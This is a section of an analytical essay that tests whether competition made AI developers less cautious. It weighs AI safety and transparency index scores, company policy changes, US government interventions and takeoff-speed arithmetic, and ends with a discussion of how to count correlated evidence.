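In Addison's version of the prediction, revenue makes developers less cautious. If so, the developers that earn the most from AI should be the least careful. Two indexes allow a rough comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

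*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower measure, how much companies disclose. Two team members independently scored each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more.

| Developer | Safety score, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Safety grade since winter 2025 | Transparency score, December 2025 (out of 100) |
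|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Same | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Lower | 35 |
| Google | 2.01 | Same | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Higher | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Lower | Not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Same | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Lower | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Lower | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded before | 18 |

This is nearly the opposite of what Addison's version predicts. Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling AI and sell a lot of it, have the two highest safety scores. The companies with failing scores, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, earn far less from selling AI.

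However, rich companies can pay for more of the things that raise a safety index score, such as large test suites, bug bounties and grants to outside researchers. They also build the most dangerous models. The reviewers judged every company against the same absolute standard, so the maker of Mythos, with a score of 2.66, could still pose more risk than a company that scored 0.33 but makes a much weaker model.

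Revenue may also be the wrong measure of exposure to competition. In Armstrong's model the weaker teams take more risks, and in New York the newest garages were the most lenient. By that reasoning, developers trying to catch up are under the most pressure, and they do score worst. The ranking is therefore evidence against the idea that revenue alone makes companies careless, but it is compatible with rivalry making them so. The higher-scoring developers could equally well be more careful because they are wealthier, face stricter laws at home, or have founders who care more about safety.

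The two rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight developers in both. But the agreement partly reflects a shared weakness, since both indexes depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety and has to assume official reports are true. It also campaigns against uncontrolled development of superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be made safe.

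Changes over time should be more informative than rankings, because they compare each company with itself. The institute's first index, in 2024, gave Anthropic a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post about the results. By July 2026 Anthropic had a C+, OpenAI and Google each had a C, and Meta had risen from an F to a D+. So the leading companies' grades improved during two years of intense competition, although four of the eight companies graded in winter 2025 later received lower grades. Some of those declines may come from a change in method, because the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

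The transparency scores are even harder to compare across years. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to a new procedure in 2024 that let companies publish information through the index. For 2025, they raised the standard for several indicators and left only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

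Companies did become less willing to take part. Seven submitted reports in 2025, compared with 14 the year before, and some stopped sharing information they had disclosed earlier. For example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs no longer says how much computing power it used for training. This is evidence of growing secrecy, which competition might explain, but a company can become more secretive without becoming less careful.

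Wan and colleagues think the scores mainly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressure on the whole industry. Their evidence is the wide range of scores, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image generator Midjourney. If the market forced everyone to be secretive, IBM could not have scored 95. But IBM and the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not racing to build the strongest models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are in that race, and all three scored between 35 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid the bottom of the index but see little reason to reach the top.

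The leaders' choice of what to keep secret is more revealing. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 0% on disclosing the computing power behind their models, which would help rivals, but 80% on explaining the models' safeguards, more than twice the average. The two companies seem to be responding to competition, but in a way that leaves room for openness about safety.

Business customers seem to encourage openness too. The four companies that sell only to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that also sell to consumers. But one of the four, Amazon, scored 39, and four companies are too few to separate the effect of selling only to businesses from that of staying out of the race.

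### Policy, China and experience

Other causes could have produced many of the same changes, but they would not all have led to the same timing or the same wording in company policies.

| Possible cause | What one would expect | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between companies | Haste near a rival's launch; promises that depend on what rivals do | Fits Google in 2023 and the competitor clauses; fits the pauses of 2026 badly |
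| Profit without rivalry | Products come before safety even at a company with a long lead | Fits OpenAI's refusal of chips in 2023–24 |
| American policy | Less caution when the government discourages it, more when the government demands it | Cannot explain 2023; fits 2026 well |
| Rivalry with China | Little loss of caution before Chinese developers came close in January 2025 | Cannot explain Bard, GPT-4o or Anthropic's clause of October 2024 |
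| Learning about safeguards | Companies keep what works and drop what doesn't, whatever rivals do | Fits Anthropic's stronger weapons filters; does not explain competitor clauses |

The competitor clauses suggest that competition influenced the policies. A company that discovers a safeguard is impossible has a reason to stop promising it, but no reason to promise it on condition that its rivals adopt it too. That condition makes sense only if the company worries about falling behind or thinks its own restraint would be pointless. Competition doesn't necessarily explain everything else in the policies, since Anthropic also rewrote thresholds that had turned out to be vague.

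American policy has pushed developers toward both more and less caution. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and released the model to the public on 9 July. Competition had not eased, but both models reached the public later or less freely than the companies had planned. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has now told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. It also says that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does.

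A developer that can lose a product within days of launch is in much the same position as a reactor owner. These interventions also complicate any comparison between 2023 and 2026. If outside testing became longer in 2026, that could be because the government wanted it. Competition might still have been reducing caution at the same time, but this would not be visible in the total amount of testing.

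Rivalry with China is harder to rule out as a cause in the later years. OpenAI and Google both added competitor clauses within three months of the release of DeepSeek's R1, and neither limited its clause to American rivals. But in the two clearest cases of a competitor's product changing a company's plans, Google's response to ChatGPT and OpenAI's response to Gemini 3, both companies were American.

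### Whether gradual progress was necessary

Even if competition did reduce caution, this might have nothing to do with gradual takeoff. One could object that takeoff has not been gradual in the economic sense, or that companies racing for a single final prize would have hurried just as much. These objections need separate answers.

The first objection starts from how little AI has changed the economy compared with what it can do. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years but hardly affect world output until shortly before it became transformative. In a reply to that post, Christiano works out when this would happen. Suppose human workers produce a constant 100 units a year and AI can do exactly the same work.

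- If AI's output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 units to 300, because the total rises from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years AI grew from about 1 unit to 100, and the total from 101 to 200. With a little ordinary growth added, output doubled in those four years, so the takeoff just counts as slow by Christiano's definition.
- If AI's output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only 50 units, as the total goes from 150 to 300. Before that, the economy had grown by only half, so the takeoff counts as fast.

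OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, and Anthropic's has grown much faster. If the output of all AI kept growing at rates like these, the takeoff could count as fast even though AI had improved gradually and earned hundreds of billions of dollars first. Christiano expects several things to slow this growth, including the time needed to build computers and the fact that AI and people are often more productive together. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his definition, at 40 to 50%, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow.

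Some people who expected a fast takeoff also say that smooth progress so far doesn't test their view, because they expected the jump to come once AI could do AI research. They may be right, and the jump may still come. But the prediction about caution depends only on gradual progress and early revenue, which have already happened, and not on world output or how the transition ends.

The objection about a final prize is more serious. In the models by Armstrong and Gan, teams take too little care even though they have no sales before the finish, or don't care about them. If developers hurry because they want to be first to superintelligence, they might have hurried just as much without chatbots or subscriptions to sell.

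The early cases look commercial. Google feared losing search business, and Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing to win users from Google. OpenAI's code red in December 2025 was meant to keep people on ChatGPT. The companies could have made all of these decisions without believing in superintelligence.

In 2026, by contrast, Coxon's complaint, the open letter against Anthropic and the argument over pausing are mostly about AI that improves itself, and so about the final stretch of AI development. Early revenue also can't be what made DeepSeek careless. It has one of the lowest safety scores, but its owner, a Chinese hedge fund, pays for its research, and it gives its models away.

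Early revenue could still have made the final race worse. Customers and investors impressed by AI products paid for the chips that several companies are now using to approach self-improving AI at about the same time. Without that money, there might have been fewer competitors, or one of them might have had a longer lead. This effect is plausible but indirect, and a few rich governments or companies could have paid for a similar race.

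### Counting each fact once

How strong a case these signs make together depends on whether they are independent, so simply adding them up could overstate it. The following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that competition did or did not reduce caution, and then learns of four signs, each three times as likely to appear if it did. If the signs are independent, the ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the probability rises from 50% to almost 99%. If all four reflect one underlying fact, the ratio stays near 3 and the probability rises only to about 75%.

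One can avoid the mistake by asking how much more likely each new sign is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given what one already knows. For two signs A and B, the combined ratio is the ratio for A multiplied by the ratio for B once A is known. If B was bound to follow from A whether or not the hypothesis is true, the ratio for B is 1 and B adds no evidence.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment shows how one event can be counted as several pieces of evidence. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's findings, and the organisers of the November statement cited the same decision. The decision, the criticism in the index, the article and the statement are therefore mostly one piece of evidence.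 The same is true of the many articles that repeated what the Financial Times' eight sources said about OpenAI's testing.

The table grades the main kinds of evidence. Evidence is direct if it connects a change in caution to a rival, and indirect if it shows only the change or only the competitive pressure.

| Evidence | Directness | Independence from the rest | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
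| Google's reaction to ChatGPT | High | High | Google had been slow as well as cautious |
| Competitor clauses | High | Medium; companies may have copied one another | METR had recommended a similar exception |
| Anthropic's dropped pause commitment | Medium; the company itself cites rivals | Medium; much other evidence repeats it | The first policy was badly designed |
| Hurried tests of GPT-4o and o3 | Medium; some testers blamed rivals | Medium; both concern OpenAI | Automated tests and smaller updates |
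| Departures and dismissals | Low; most people gave other reasons | Low; many shared the same managers | Distrust of leaders, advertising, military work |
| The two indexes | Low | Low; both rely on what companies publish | Wealth, new laws and changes in scoring |
| Studies of other industries | Low; they don't involve AI | High | Different customers and regulators |

Google's reaction and the competitor clauses are the most valuable pair because they involve different decisions, made more than a year apart, and the evidence for one doesn't come from the other. If each favoured the hypothesis three to one, together they would favour it about nine to one. Even many more articles about Anthropic's policy would hardly change that.

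Evidence that developers can resist competition needs the same scrutiny. OpenAI's first pause, Amodei's September essay and Anthropic's later delay may all largely reflect a single accident, the July attack. OpenAI paused because of it, and Amodei named it as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down.
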